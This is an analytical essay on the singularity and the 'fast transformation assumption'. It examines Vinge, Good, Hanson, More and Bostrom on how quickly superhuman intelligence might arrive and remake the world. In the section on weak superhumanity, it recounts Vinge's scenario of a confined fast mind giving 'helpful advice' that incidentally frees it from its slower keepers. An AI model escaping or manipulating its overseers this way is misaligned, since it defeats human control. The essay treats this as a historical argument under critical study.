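# The fast transformation assumption: is a rapid transition to posthuman intelligence likely, and is it desirable?

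## What does the fast transformation assumption claim?

The fast transformation assumption is the claim that greater-than-human intelligence, once it exists, will remake the world very quickly. The intelligence could be a machine or an enhanced person, and "very quickly" has meant anything from a few hours to a few years. The best-known statement of the idea is *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper that the mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) gave at a NASA symposium. The assumption's name is just a description and has no known inventor. The assumption covers several claims, which supporters have tended to state together.

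### Transhumanists, Extropians and the posthuman

Much of the early argument took place among people who called themselves transhumanists and wanted some kind of transformation to happen. *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013) describes transhumanism as a class of philosophies that seek the further evolution of human life beyond its present form through science and technology, guided by "life-promoting" values. In practice, that meant much longer lives, better minds, and bodies and moods that people could choose for themselves.

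The biologist Julian Huxley used the word "transhumanism" in 1957, but the modern movement formed around the philosopher Max More. In 1988 he and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy*, a magazine named for the opposite of entropy, and in 1992 they founded the Extropy Institute. Its followers called themselves Extropians. The institute's email list became the place where transhumanists argued at length about future technology, and its regulars included the economist Robin Hanson and Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who also appears often in this debate, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly to make the movement more respectable in universities.

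They hoped to become "posthuman". In a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), More described the posthuman condition as one of agelessness, superintelligence and the power to reshape one's own body, intellect and emotions. He called the stage on the way there "transhuman". The philosopher David Roden (2011), in *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, later defined posthumans as descendants of present humans, in a wide sense of "descendant", who had ceased to be human through a history of technical alteration. Roden chose the neutral word "alteration" over words such as "enhancement", leaving open whether becoming posthuman would be an improvement.

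The term "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, traces its use here to the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who in 1958 recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge tied the word to superhuman intelligence and made it popular, notably through his 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*. In 1998 Hanson collected comments on the idea, along with Vinge's replies, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Vinge explained there that he was using "singularity" as a metaphor for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to take over. Many readers wrongly thought he meant that something would become infinite, and some dismissed the whole subject as unphysical for that reason.

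The speed of change mattered personally to these people. More's best guess was that the posthuman transition would come around the middle of the twenty-first century. He told Kurzweil that he would be in his eighties or nineties by then and hoped he was being too pessimistic. For someone who expects technology to end ageing, a twenty-year delay can mean dying instead of living indefinitely. Expectations of speed also affected how people behaved. More complained that a "distressing number" of life-extension advocates seemed not to exercise or eat well because they trusted medicine to cure ageing before they died. He called people who waited for others to deliver the future "Passive Singularitarians".

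The speed of the transition also affected whether thinking ahead was worthwhile. Vinge called speculation about superhuman minds fun, and added that it would be a matter of life and death if the transition turned out to be gradual. If everything changed overnight, people would have little chance to act on their conclusions.

### Five claims in one

The assumption, as its supporters and critics have discussed it, contains at least these five claims:

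- (a) Superhuman intelligence arrives soon. Vinge put a window on it in 1993: he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.
- (b) Human-level AI leads almost at once to superintelligence. Human-level AI here means a machine that matches people across the whole range of intellectual work, and superintelligence an intellect well beyond the best humans in practically every field. The statistician I. J. Good had given the usual reason in 1965: designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a very intelligent machine could design a better one, and so on in an "intelligence explosion".
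- (c) Superintelligence remakes the world within days or weeks.
- (d) Nobody can know beforehand what follows.
- (e) The change is to be welcomed.

Some of the five claims can be true while others are false. If superintelligence arrives in 2150 and takes over and rebuilds the world's industry within a week, (c) is true but (a) is false. If it arrives in 2030 but takes fifty years to change daily life, because factories take time to build and institutions take time to adapt, the reverse holds. In either case (b) could be true or false, since the first human-level machine might have appeared a month before the superintelligence or forty years before it. A person who expects either outcome could also think it good or bad.

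Careful writers distinguished some of these claims from the start. Bostrom (2006), in *How long before superintelligence?*, argues that superhuman AI will arrive within the first third of "the next century" (the text dates from the 1990s, so this means the present century). He discusses separately how fast superintelligence would follow human-level AI. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, More separated (b) from (c) and objected to each on different grounds.

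Hanson thought Vinge's scenario was radical because of its timing. *Singularity* (Hanson 1998), a message to the Extropian list, pointed out that most thoughtful people would hesitate to set limits on what our descendants might do if they survived and kept improving their technology for another billion years. Superhuman machines and a world we cannot picture are easy enough to accept on that scale. In Vinge's version, the machines appear within a few decades and then transform themselves and the world within a few years. Hanson objected that such a short timescale needed its own argument, and that Vinge had supplied little more than an analogy.

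It is easy to suppose that (b) at least requires runaway self-improvement. It doesn't. Sandberg gives a simple model, based on a sketch by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the singularity's most ardent advocates on the Extropian list. Hold human intelligence constant, and let machine intelligence grow along a straight line from a very low start:

Y(t) = a + bt

People are bad at noticing differences between systems far less intelligent than themselves, and much better at noticing differences near their own level. So if machine intelligence grows steadily, as a + bt, the intelligence people perceive might grow more like e^(a + bt). Machines would seem to improve little for a long time and then quickly overtake people. If the range from the least to the most intelligent person has width w on the linear scale, machines cross it in time w/b, however long they took to reach its lower edge. The crossing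 is short as long as the human range is narrow compared with the pace of improvement. The model makes the strong assumption that one number can measure both people and machines, but it shows that machines could overtake people abruptly without their progress accelerating.

Claims (d) and (e) are hard to reconcile. Bostrom pointed out in 1998 that if people could know nothing about the world after the singularity, they would have no reason to try to bring it about in a desirable way, because they could not anticipate the effects of their actions. They would have no reason to welcome it either. Anyone who accepts (e) must therefore reject the strongest form of (d) and believe that at least a few important things about the outcome are predictable, such as what the new minds will want.

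Vinge claimed less than his readers often supposed. When he reduced his position to essentials in 1998, he claimed only that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for "another few years", and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. The first claim is a hedged version of (a), and the second is a mild version of (d). He called extreme speed a "plausible side effect", which he expected but did not include in the definition.

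### Three attempts to sort the senses

Because "singularity" covered so many claims, several people tried to separate them. Bostrom's 1998 list, which More and Vita-More reprint, has three entries. Verticality is a point at which technological development becomes extremely fast. Superintelligence is the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence. Unpredictability is a point beyond which we can predict nothing, "except maybe what we can deduce directly from physics". Bostrom thought that Vinge believed all three, but could not tell whether they all belonged to the definition. He called it a purely verbal question whether a singularity would have occurred if the first two came true and the third did not, but he thought it worth clearing up so that people would stop talking past each other.

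Sandberg had made different distinctions, which the Australian writer Damien Broderick reported in the same discussion. In the transcension, people become more than human, by augmentation or by uploading (the transfer of a mind to a computer), and turn into something wholly different and unknowable. The inflexion point is the moment when growth begins to slow on the S-shaped curve of progress. The prediction horizon, or wall, is the date after which we can no longer foresee or understand much of what happens. Sandberg regarded the transcension as the most dangerous of these ideas because he thought it was so overwhelming that discussions stopped there, much as a believer might close a question by invoking the will of God.

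The inflexion point looks out of place on such a list, since it describes a slowdown. The mathematics in Sandberg makes clearer why it belongs. Let X be the stock of knowledge, K the most that can ever be known, and r a growth rate. Then

X′(t) = r(K − X)X

While X is small, knowledge grows almost exponentially. Growth is fastest when X reaches half of K, then slows as less remains to discover. The steep middle stretch may be very brief on a historical scale. People living through it could easily mistake it for runaway growth, and only later find that they had been near the point where growth begins to slow.

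More offered Kurzweil three versions of his own in 2002. Singularity #1 is again the wall, which More noticed takes two forms. Some people attach it to a fixed date, often around 2035. Others see it as a moving horizon, which gets closer as faster progress shortens the distance we can see ahead, but also recedes as we advance. Singularity #2 is the AI singularity, which More associated with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In this version, superintelligent AI follows immediately from human-level AI and leaves people behind in a runaway acceleration, unless the machines are kind enough to raise humans to their level. Singularity #3, the one More expected, is a surge in which change is extremely fast by historical standards but never becomes discontinuous. People may be at different stages of a surge at the same time. More thought it fairly likely, for example, that very long lives would come before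 superintelligence.

The table compares these nine senses with the first four claims. None of the nine includes claim (e), that the change is good, although More plainly hoped for his surge.

| Sense of "singularity" | (a) Superhuman intelligence soon | (b) Near-immediate jump from human-level AI | (c) World remade in days or weeks | (d) Unknowable afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: verticality | no | no | in part: very fast technology, no duration given | no |
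| Bostrom: superintelligence | in part: no date | no | no | no |
| Bostrom: unpredictability | no | no | no | yes, in the strongest form |
| Sandberg: transcension | in part: no date | no | no | yes |
| Sandberg: inflexion point | no | no | no | no |
| Sandberg: prediction horizon | no | no | no | yes |
| More #1: wall | only in some versions | no | in part: rapid, deep change | yes |
| More #2: AI singularity | in part: no date | yes | in part: runaway change, no duration given | no |
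| More #3: surge | in part: no date | no | no: fast but continuous | largely |

Only More's AI singularity contains the immediate jump from human-level machines to superintelligence, so a person can believe in a singularity in any of the other eight senses and still reject that jump. In the row for the surge, More gave up the discontinuity but kept most of the rest of the singularity idea. He still expected a posthuman future, no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100, and he thought it would be largely or even completely incomprehensible to people as they are now.

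Kurzweil's reply to him bears on (d). Kurzweil argued that a true wall would require infinite change, whereas the pace of a surge only looks infinite to those who cannot keep up. People would be enhancing their own minds along the way, so changes that baffle us today might be intelligible when they happen. At any moment someone would understand what was happening, even if only a superintelligence. On this view, unknowability applies to unenhanced observers looking ahead from the present, which is a much weaker claim than Bostrom's "predict nothing".

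Writers continued to bundle these claims together even after they had been sorted. In 2009 Sandberg listed nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature, from accelerating change to literally infinite progress (which few if any people consider plausible), and noted that even Vinge's essay mixes several of them. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* later combined four elements in its definition: a radical break in human history, AI comprehensively more intelligent than people as its trigger, outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee, and a short duration. It takes "short" to mean at most perhaps a decade, whereas More's 1998 summary of the assumption allowed "at most, a few weeks".

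### Hard and soft takeoff

The transition is usually described as a hard or soft takeoff, depending on its speed. A hard takeoff is an abrupt passage from human-level to vastly superhuman intelligence, over hours to months. A soft takeoff takes years or decades. The boundaries are loose, and in 1998 Hanson put a soft takeoff at about a century. Sandberg suggests a finer scale, based on whether change happens at the speed of computation, hardware development, human life or history. He also asks whether the takeoff is local, confined to one machine or a small group, or global, with the whole economy advancing together.

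Strictly, both terms refer only to claim (b). A machine could go from human level to far beyond it over a weekend, yet transforming the world could still take decades because it would depend on laboratories, power stations and parliaments. That would be a hard takeoff with a slow transformation. People often use "hard takeoff" to cover the effect on the world as well, and then treat an argument about software as an argument about everything else. Vinge expected a "superfast" transition, but wrote that a soft takeoff would be much safer and that he hoped for one.

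## How did Vernor Vinge argue for a sudden transition?

Vinge's reasons for expecting speed fill only a few paragraphs of his 1993 essay. Vinge gave more space to whether people could prevent or steer the event, and to what minds beyond ours might be like. His argument has six steps:

1. Technology could produce greater-than-human intelligence in four different ways.
2. Computer hardware is improving steadily enough for this to happen between 2005 and 2030.
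3. Once the new intelligence drives progress, progress will be much faster.
4. That progress will include still more intelligent minds, each arriving sooner than the last.
5. The change will therefore outrun every earlier technical revolution, perhaps in days, and the old ways of predicting will fail.
6. Competition makes it impossible to prevent.

Vinge supported step 2 with a trend and step 6 with an argument about incentives. For steps 3 to 5, which make the transition sudden, he relied on an analogy with evolution and on reasoning he took from Good.

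### Von Neumann, Good and a novelist's problem

The von Neumann remark gives the argument less support than its fame suggests. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, reported it in a single sentence, just after recalling von Neumann's worry that people might lose interest in abstract science. The sentence is about accelerating technology and changes in how people live, and doesn't mention intelligent machines. It also doesn't make clear whether von Neumann or Ulam used the word "singularity". Vinge credited von Neumann with the word but noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential, and without it he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

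Vinge took the idea of runaway self-improvement from Good, who had been developing it for years. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then "clearly occur". Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described some of the steps. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about the last million of those years involved humans. Good inferred that the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times more, and one with that of a baby Newton only slightly more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor.

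Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. By "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", and he expected fields such as medicine to make giant strides every month, which is fast but much slower than an overnight transformation. An associate editor of the book expressed doubt, noting that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them.

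Vinge quoted the version in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so he concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. He warned that the paper was speculative and offered no blueprint, but he expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". His argument does not cover how long an ultraintelligent machine would take to design the next one.

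Vinge came to the subject through fiction. The hero of his 1966 story "Bookworm, Run!" is a chimpanzee whom experimenters have raised to human intelligence. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls his opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In that piece he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and compared the resulting transition to the centre of a black hole. He thought the prospect already troubled science-fiction writers, because it made realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible. *Marooned in Realtime* gets round this difficulty with suspended animation, which, according to SF Encyclopedia, lets the story skip the period in which the singularity apparently took place.

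### Four routes and one trend

The 1993 essay lists these routes to superhuman intelligence:

- **Artificial intelligence:** computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
- **Networks:** large computer networks that "wake up", together with their users, as a superhuman entity.
- **Interfaces:** links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
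- **Biology:** improvements to the natural human intellect.

Vinge took the variety as a further reason for confidence, since any one route would be enough. But all four routes depend on progress in computer hardware. Vinge wrote that the first three depend on it largely, and in notes he added in 2003 he said that biology does too, indirectly. If hardware stopped improving, all four would suffer. Four independent routes, each with an even chance of failing, would all fail only one time in sixteen, but because these routes share a dependence, having four of them supports the forecast much less than that calculation suggests.

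Vinge thought that improving people with machines, which he called Intelligence Amplification, was very likely an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI. Evolution has already solved the hardest problems in making a human mind, and adding to one ought to be easier than working out what it is and building another from scratch. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He saw the Internet as the fastest-moving of the projects he listed and thought it might bring on the singularity before anything else did. These are reasons to expect superhuman intelligence, but they don't show how quickly it would arrive. He made a stronger claim about AI, that if a machine can equal a human at all, there is "little doubt" that people can build more intelligent ones "shortly thereafter", but he gave no separate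 argument for why it would happen shortly.

Vinge based his dates largely on the hardware trend. He made them definite because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years. Predicting machine intelligence from a hardware trend requires an estimate of how much computing a brain does, and experts disagreed enormously about that. Vinge described a workshop held by the computer company Thinking Machines in August 1992. A minority of participants thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Most accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032, which is very close to Vinge's own range. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people usually assume. If so, the computers of the day might have fallen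 short by a factor of ten billion.

The difference shifts the date by about 35 years. The optimists' thousandfold gain takes about ten doublings, and the pessimists' ten-billionfold gain takes about thirty-three. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a common version of Moore's law, the optimists' machine would arrive around 2007 and the pessimists' around 2042, well outside the window.

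Vinge expected the software to take "lots of false starts and experimentation", so he thought self-aware machines would appear only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. He offered no trend for software. Steady improvement in hardware alone is a reason to expect steady change, so his argument for a sudden transition needed another basis.

### Machines as faster simulators

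Vinge argued from a comparison with evolution, which he called the best analogy he could see. He set it out again in 1998, in a reply to Bostrom that Hanson quoted on the Extropian list. The comparison has three stages.

Natural selection tests designs by building them. When the climate turns cold, a species gets thicker fur only after many generations in which thin-furred animals leave fewer young. The world "acts as its own simulator", as Vinge put it, so the test takes as long as the events themselves. People can run the test in their heads instead. A person who feels cold can picture a coat, notice that it needs sleeves, and sew one the same week. Vinge put the speedup at "thousands of times" in the essay and at "several orders of magnitude" in 1998. In Vinge's third stage, computers run such simulations faster than brains can, and progress speeds up again by a similar factor.

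Taken literally, the analogy implies very short times. If machines made progress a thousand times faster than people, a century of human progress would take them about five weeks. Vinge didn't make this calculation, and the analogy doesn't establish how much faster machines would be.

The first two stages describe a real mechanism, since trying something in imagination is usually quicker than trying it in the world. The third extrapolates from one earlier jump, and the new jump is of a different kind. People gained speed by testing things in their heads instead of in the world. A faster computer speeds up tests that already take place in a head or a machine, but it does not speed up those that still have to take place in the world. Hanson objected that past growth had not followed the speed of brains or processors.

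Vinge added Good's runaway argument to the analogy. He wrote that there "seems no reason" why faster progress would not include the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". This leaves doubters to supply a reason, and one possible reason is that each improvement in intelligence may be harder to find than the last. The intervals between improvements keep shrinking only if the designers improve faster than the problems get harder, and Vinge did not discuss whether they would.

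He was also inconsistent about how short the transition would be. In one paragraph he wrote that change might come "in the blink of an eye", and that developments once thought a million years off would likely happen "in the next century". He cited a science-fiction story, Greg Bear's "Blood Music", for a transformation that takes hours. He expected the trigger to be a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers, who might think they were only adjusting some parameters. He acknowledged "I have only analogies to point to" about what would follow a month or two later, or a day or two later. His analogy was the rise of humankind, which took much longer than two months.

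### The fast dog

Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-like mind that runs faster, from strong superhumanity, a mind that is better in kind. He drew this distinction when discussing the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, who had suggested locking superhuman machines away and using only their results.

Vinge asked the reader to imagine being confined to a house, with limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that over some years of your own time, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. At that ratio, one minute for the masters is almost two years for you, and two weeks is about 38,000 years. Vinge thought a mind of this sort would probably "burn out" within a few weeks of outside time.

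Vinge used a dog to illustrate strong superhumanity. He asked whether a dog's mind, sped up enormously so that it lived through a thousand years of experience in a short time, would gain any human insight. Presumably it wouldn't, because it would only have had a great many dog thoughts quickly. Vinge allowed that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. He admitted that strong superhumanity was hard to describe, but he expected such minds to communicate much faster than speech allows and to copy and merge parts of themselves.

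Vinge's example of a dog mind run at high speed exposes a problem in his own argument. In his simulation analogy, machines run the same kind of "what if" faster than we do, which at best supports weak superhumanity. Yet he thought our best guesses about the world after the singularity should start from strong superhumanity. That requires rewiring the mind, which faster hardware alone doesn't do. Someone could therefore accept all his claims about hardware progress and still expect only existing kinds of minds running faster.

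Vinge acknowledged in 1998, when he discussed uploads, that people who think very fast would still be a large change. He wrote that uploading, in its most conservative form, gives only weak superhumanity. The uploads would not become much greater "within themselves", but to everyone outside they would be superhuman in a sense. So one version of the fast transformation requires only faster thinking. It is less strange than the version Vinge is famous for, and its pace still depends on how much of the work fast thinking can do.

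### Why he thought nobody could stop it

Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. Each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, he argued, so a country that forbids one ensures that somebody else gets it first. He used the same reasoning against building protective rules into the machines. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than an unrestricted one, so competitors would favour the unrestricted one.

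This is a substantive argument because its mechanism can operate whether or not anyone wants the outcome, but it has gaps. Vinge assumed that nobody could enforce a shared ban, and he mentioned only fictional bans, such as the law in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* against machines in the likeness of the human mind. He did not examine how real agreements on dangerous technologies had fared. The argument also does not bear directly on speed, since competitors who feel unable to stop may keep going for a week or for a hundred years. By writing "can", Vinge also left open whether the runaway is possible at all. He softened the conclusion a little by comparing people to the small things that set off an avalanche, meaning that they could choose some of the initial conditions even if they could not prevent the transition.

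### What a world without a singularity would look like

Unlike many forecasters, Vinge described what people would see if he were wrong. In the essay, he considered that the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle might be right that thinking machines are impractical, or that neurons might be so powerful that computers would remain far behind. Hardware performance would then begin to level off in the early 2000s, because designing better chips had become too complicated and nobody could automate the work. Machines would be very powerful, with digital signal processing so good that it looked analogue, but nothing would ever "wake up". People would probably regard this period as a golden age, and it would also be an end of progress, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969.

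Vinge came to think that this passage had missed the best objection. Vinge (2013), in *Technological Singularity*, a reprint of the essay with notes he wrote in 2003, names software complexity as the strongest argument against the singularity. People might have all the hardware they need and still be unable to organise it into anything superhuman. He expressed the idea as "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which he had already put to the 1998 discussion: the most that a software system can achieve grows with the logarithm of the power of its hardware. In symbols, with E for the effectiveness of the software, H for the power of the hardware and k a constant,

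E = k log H

If hardware doubles every T years from a starting level H₀, then H = H₀ · 2^(t/T), and

E = k log H₀ + (k log 2)(t/T)

Exponential growth in hardware then gives only linear growth in what the software can do, because each doubling adds the same fixed amount. Vinge did not claim that this principle was true, and he called his own statement of it "a bungle" because he had no way to measure the effectiveness of software. But it shows how the hardware trend could continue for decades without any runaway.

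Vinge also listed signs to watch for. If large software projects kept failing and programmers kept treating systems as deterministic engineering, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If people began to get results from very powerful hardware by non-deterministic, biological methods, the singularity was probably on its way, and within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described "in animal (or at least biological) terms". He expected people to accept animal-like unpredictability even in systems on which lives depended, and cited the fictional dog Lassie as a precedent. Another sign would be lasting technological unemployment, rather than jobs moving between sectors. A third would be that the most effective research organisations no longer ran short of scientists and engineers. These signs make the forecast easier to check than the essay's claims about an exponential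 runaway do, but they concern whether superhuman intelligence is coming, not how abruptly it would arrive.

### The 1998 restatement

When critics pressed him in 1998, Vinge fell back on the two claims already described, that superhuman intelligence is plausible fairly soon and that progress under it will be harder to understand. The table compares them with the essay.

| Question | 1993 essay | 1998 restatement |
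|---|---|---|
| When does it arrive? | He would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030 | A "plausible eventuality" if progress continues "for another few years" |
| Do the new minds build better ones? | Yes, at ever shorter intervals | No claim |
| How fast is the change? | Probably faster than any earlier technical revolution | No claim |
| Can people understand it? | "our models must be discarded" | "qualitatively less understandable" |
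| Can people prevent it? | Not if it is possible at all | No claim |

The right-hand column contains none of the claims that made the essay alarming. Somebody who expected a comfortable transition lasting a century could accept both of the remaining claims, as could somebody who doubted that machines would ever improve themselves. The claim about understanding had also become weaker. In 1995, according to Elon University's records, Vinge told *Wired* that things would be "completely unknowable beyond that point".

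Vinge weakened his claim partly because he had come to find it more plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind would be no deeper than a human one. Such a being would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition. It would sort and connect vast amounts of information below the level of awareness, as humans do with much of theirs, and people could imagine it fairly well. Vinge's intuition still favoured the stronger claim that people could not imagine such a mind, but he admitted that he had no "killer argument" for it.

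In a message that Hanson forwarded to the list on 16 September 1998, Vinge described three possible scenarios: no singularity (or none that anyone could recognise), a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. He linked the speed of the transition to the route taken, and saw a "high possibility of a hard takeoff" with AI. Intelligence Amplification might develop slowly and then become explosive, and it could surprise the public by growing out of research that seemed unrelated. The gentlest route was "Metaman", the writer Gregory Stock's name for humanity and its technology seen as one compound creature. Vinge recalled an audience member at a 1982 AI conference saying that this version had happened centuries ago.

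In the same message, Vinge still ranked a sudden transition as the most likely outcome, though he no longer included one among the claims he would defend. He called betting "really foolish now", but he put a "very hard takeoff" first, arising from computing spread finely across many small devices. He ranked no singularity second, on the grounds that people might never learn to manage software complexity, and Intelligence Amplification and Metaman tied for third. He attached no probabilities to the ranking, and the top two outcomes were close to opposites.

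Hanson had organised the discussion to examine a specific thesis, but he gave up. He began his reply, quoted in *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds* (Lorrey, 1998), with "O.K. Uncle" and concluded that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans."

### Hundreds of hours or a hundred years

Vinge said little about how a fast mind would quickly change the physical world. He came closest to an argument in his 1998 reply to Sandberg about the spread of technology. He believed that the world was entering an era of "instant" or "throw-away" infrastructure. New technologies, he thought, would be so much better and so easy to install that people would have to adopt them even where they had invested enormously in the old ones. He told another commentator that superhuman beings would soon have their own infrastructure and depend little on the people who stayed behind.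 Both remarks are conjectures, and he gave no example of a large system being replaced that quickly.

In the 2003 notes, Vinge still considered the window of 2005 to 2030 reasonable, and he finally put figures on the two kinds of takeoff. In a hard takeoff, the transition to superhuman control takes "just a few hundred hours", or one to a few weeks. A soft takeoff takes decades, perhaps more than a century. He again used "Blood Music" to illustrate the hard version, and he referred readers to Moravec's book *Robot* for the soft one. He did not argue there that a hard takeoff was more likely, but he did say that a soft one would leave far more room for planning. He also continued to take the third scenario seriously, and in 2007 he gave a talk to the Long Now Foundation titled "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

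## Why did some transhumanists want the assumption examined?

Most of the people who wanted the fast transformation assumption examined were looking forward to a posthuman future themselves. They were troubled by how readily others in their circle believed it would arrive suddenly, and by how that belief affected their thinking and plans.

The movement's own principles also required scrutiny. The sociologist James Hughes (2002), in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, reprints the Extropian Principles, in which More told followers to shun "blind faith". More's 2000 version made rational thinking a separate principle. Torres (2009), in *Rational Capitulationism*, complained that transhumanists took progress for granted, and appealed to what Bostrom had called the "willingness to reexamine assumptions as we go along". By those standards, Extropians should not have taken the singularity on trust.

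### Thirty-four invitations

By 1998 people had discussed the singularity thousands of times, but Hanson thought they rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version, including Good, Moravec, Drexler and Stent, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the physicist Freeman Dyson, and the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long. None of those eight contributed. The thirteen contributors were Hanson himself, the science-fiction writers Gregory Benford, David Brin and Damien Broderick, and nine others, most of them from transhumanist circles.

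Vinge answered the comments, and from 6 to 20 September anyone on the Extropian list could join the argument. Extropy Online, the movement's web magazine, then published the comments, the replies and a selection of the posts. In its announcement, the magazine called the concept "a black hole in the Extropian worldview", because no light could be shed on what lay beyond it.

The choice of participants affected which claims were criticized. Vinge remarked that the people he usually talked to doubted that anyone could build a machine equal to a human. The commentators mostly accepted that such a machine was possible and criticized his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. The exercise therefore did little to test the claim that outsiders found hardest to believe.

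### Why Hanson tested one author

In a selection of fifteen posts from the debate, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) argue about method almost as much as about the future. John Clark, a list member, pointed out that AI was only one path to a singularity, that nanotechnology was another and quantum computing perhaps a third, and that one path was enough. Hanson replied that this was the basic problem. Many people expected big, fast change, but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it, so discussions broke up into lists of possibilities and nobody examined any single view thoroughly. He wanted everyone to concentrate on the opinions of Vinge, the person most associated with the word "singularity". He declined to answer Bostrom's case for a transition through nanotechnology and uploads because he believed Vinge had disowned it.

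On 7 September, in the message that asked for an argument for Vinge's short timescale, Hanson reduced the analogy with evolution to one sentence that people could check: the rate of progress rises with the speed of the processors involved. Taking economic growth as the measure of progress, he saw two problems:

- Growth sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, while the processors (human brains) ran at the same speed throughout.
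- Over the last century computer processors became vastly faster, and growth rates hardly rose.

He added that even if the rule were true, nobody could work out the timing from it without first knowing how much a given gain in speed accelerates progress.

Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, gave the best answer. He suggested that computers might contribute little until they passed some threshold, and that their total power might matter more than their speed. If that total kept growing, machines would do most of the thinking on Earth within a few decades, and the ability to solve problems might grow in proportion. Hanson called this a plausible way to think about growth. He estimated that the economy might double every two years if computing power came to dominate it and kept growing at its existing rate. The economy would then be about a thousand times larger after twenty years, far faster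 growth than in any earlier period. But this would still take twenty years rather than a few weeks, and Hanson wasn't sure it was fast enough to be what Vinge had in mind.

Yudkowsky rejected Hanson's approach. On 11 September he wrote that Hanson was treating the singularity as a concept in Vinge's mind, whereas he regarded it as a real event that happens to a civilisation: "I'm asking about *Earth's* Singularity." He added that Vinge was busy, and that a coherent analysis supporting Vinge's vision ought to count even if it came from somebody else.

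He was right that what happens matters more in the end than how Vinge worded his claims, since a flaw in the wording would not stop anything from happening. But a claim about the Earth still has to be specific enough that it could be wrong, and Hanson was trying to get Vinge to make his claims that specific. If Vinge couldn't or wouldn't defend them, Hanson said, he would settle for a consensus that Vinge had not supported them. Yudkowsky offered his own theory as a substitute, but Hanson found it opaque and thought its assumptions were too unusual for it to replace Vinge's.

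### An old hope in new terms

Brin put the singularity in a long line of hopes for transcendence. For most of history people had sought a higher state through prayer, moral behaviour or mental discipline. In the last century some had looked to technique instead. Marxists and Freudians had models of society or the mind which they thought would make people happier if applied. Eugenics, cheap nuclear power, space colonies and internet encryption had each attracted similar enthusiasm, often along with contempt for ordinary society. Brin still thought the singularity very likely, but his reason was itself an example of such hope, since he said the alternative was "simply too awful to accept".

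According to More, the idea deserved critical examination because it was so attractive. It combined the excitement of new technology with the Christian hope of an end time. Such an idea can spread whether or not it is true, so its popularity, even among clever people, is weak evidence for it. Broderick, who believed in the singularity and had written a book about it, said it was a pity that the expected date was so close to those "proposed by the superstitious".

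Vinge conceded much of this. He suspected that he had come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met some inner need. When Yudkowsky commented that the singularity was both good and practically unavoidable, Vinge wanted to say "Yes, yes!", but he distrusted the feeling. He wrote that the same pairing of "good" with "inevitable" had driven many of the most successful ideologies, whether or not their claims were true, though he added that the combination is sometimes true.

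In his 2002 conversation with More, recorded in More and Kurzweil, Kurzweil reversed the objection by suggesting that people may long for salvation in order to anticipate the singularity, and that religions had hijacked the longing. More asked who could have given people such an inclination, since he saw no evidence that anyone had designed them. He offered a simpler explanation, that people want to understand and solve problems, and those who feel helpless like to believe that a higher power can do it for them, whether a god, the government or a car mechanic. More's argument was stronger, because natural selection does not act on future needs and so could not have prepared people for an event thousands of years away.

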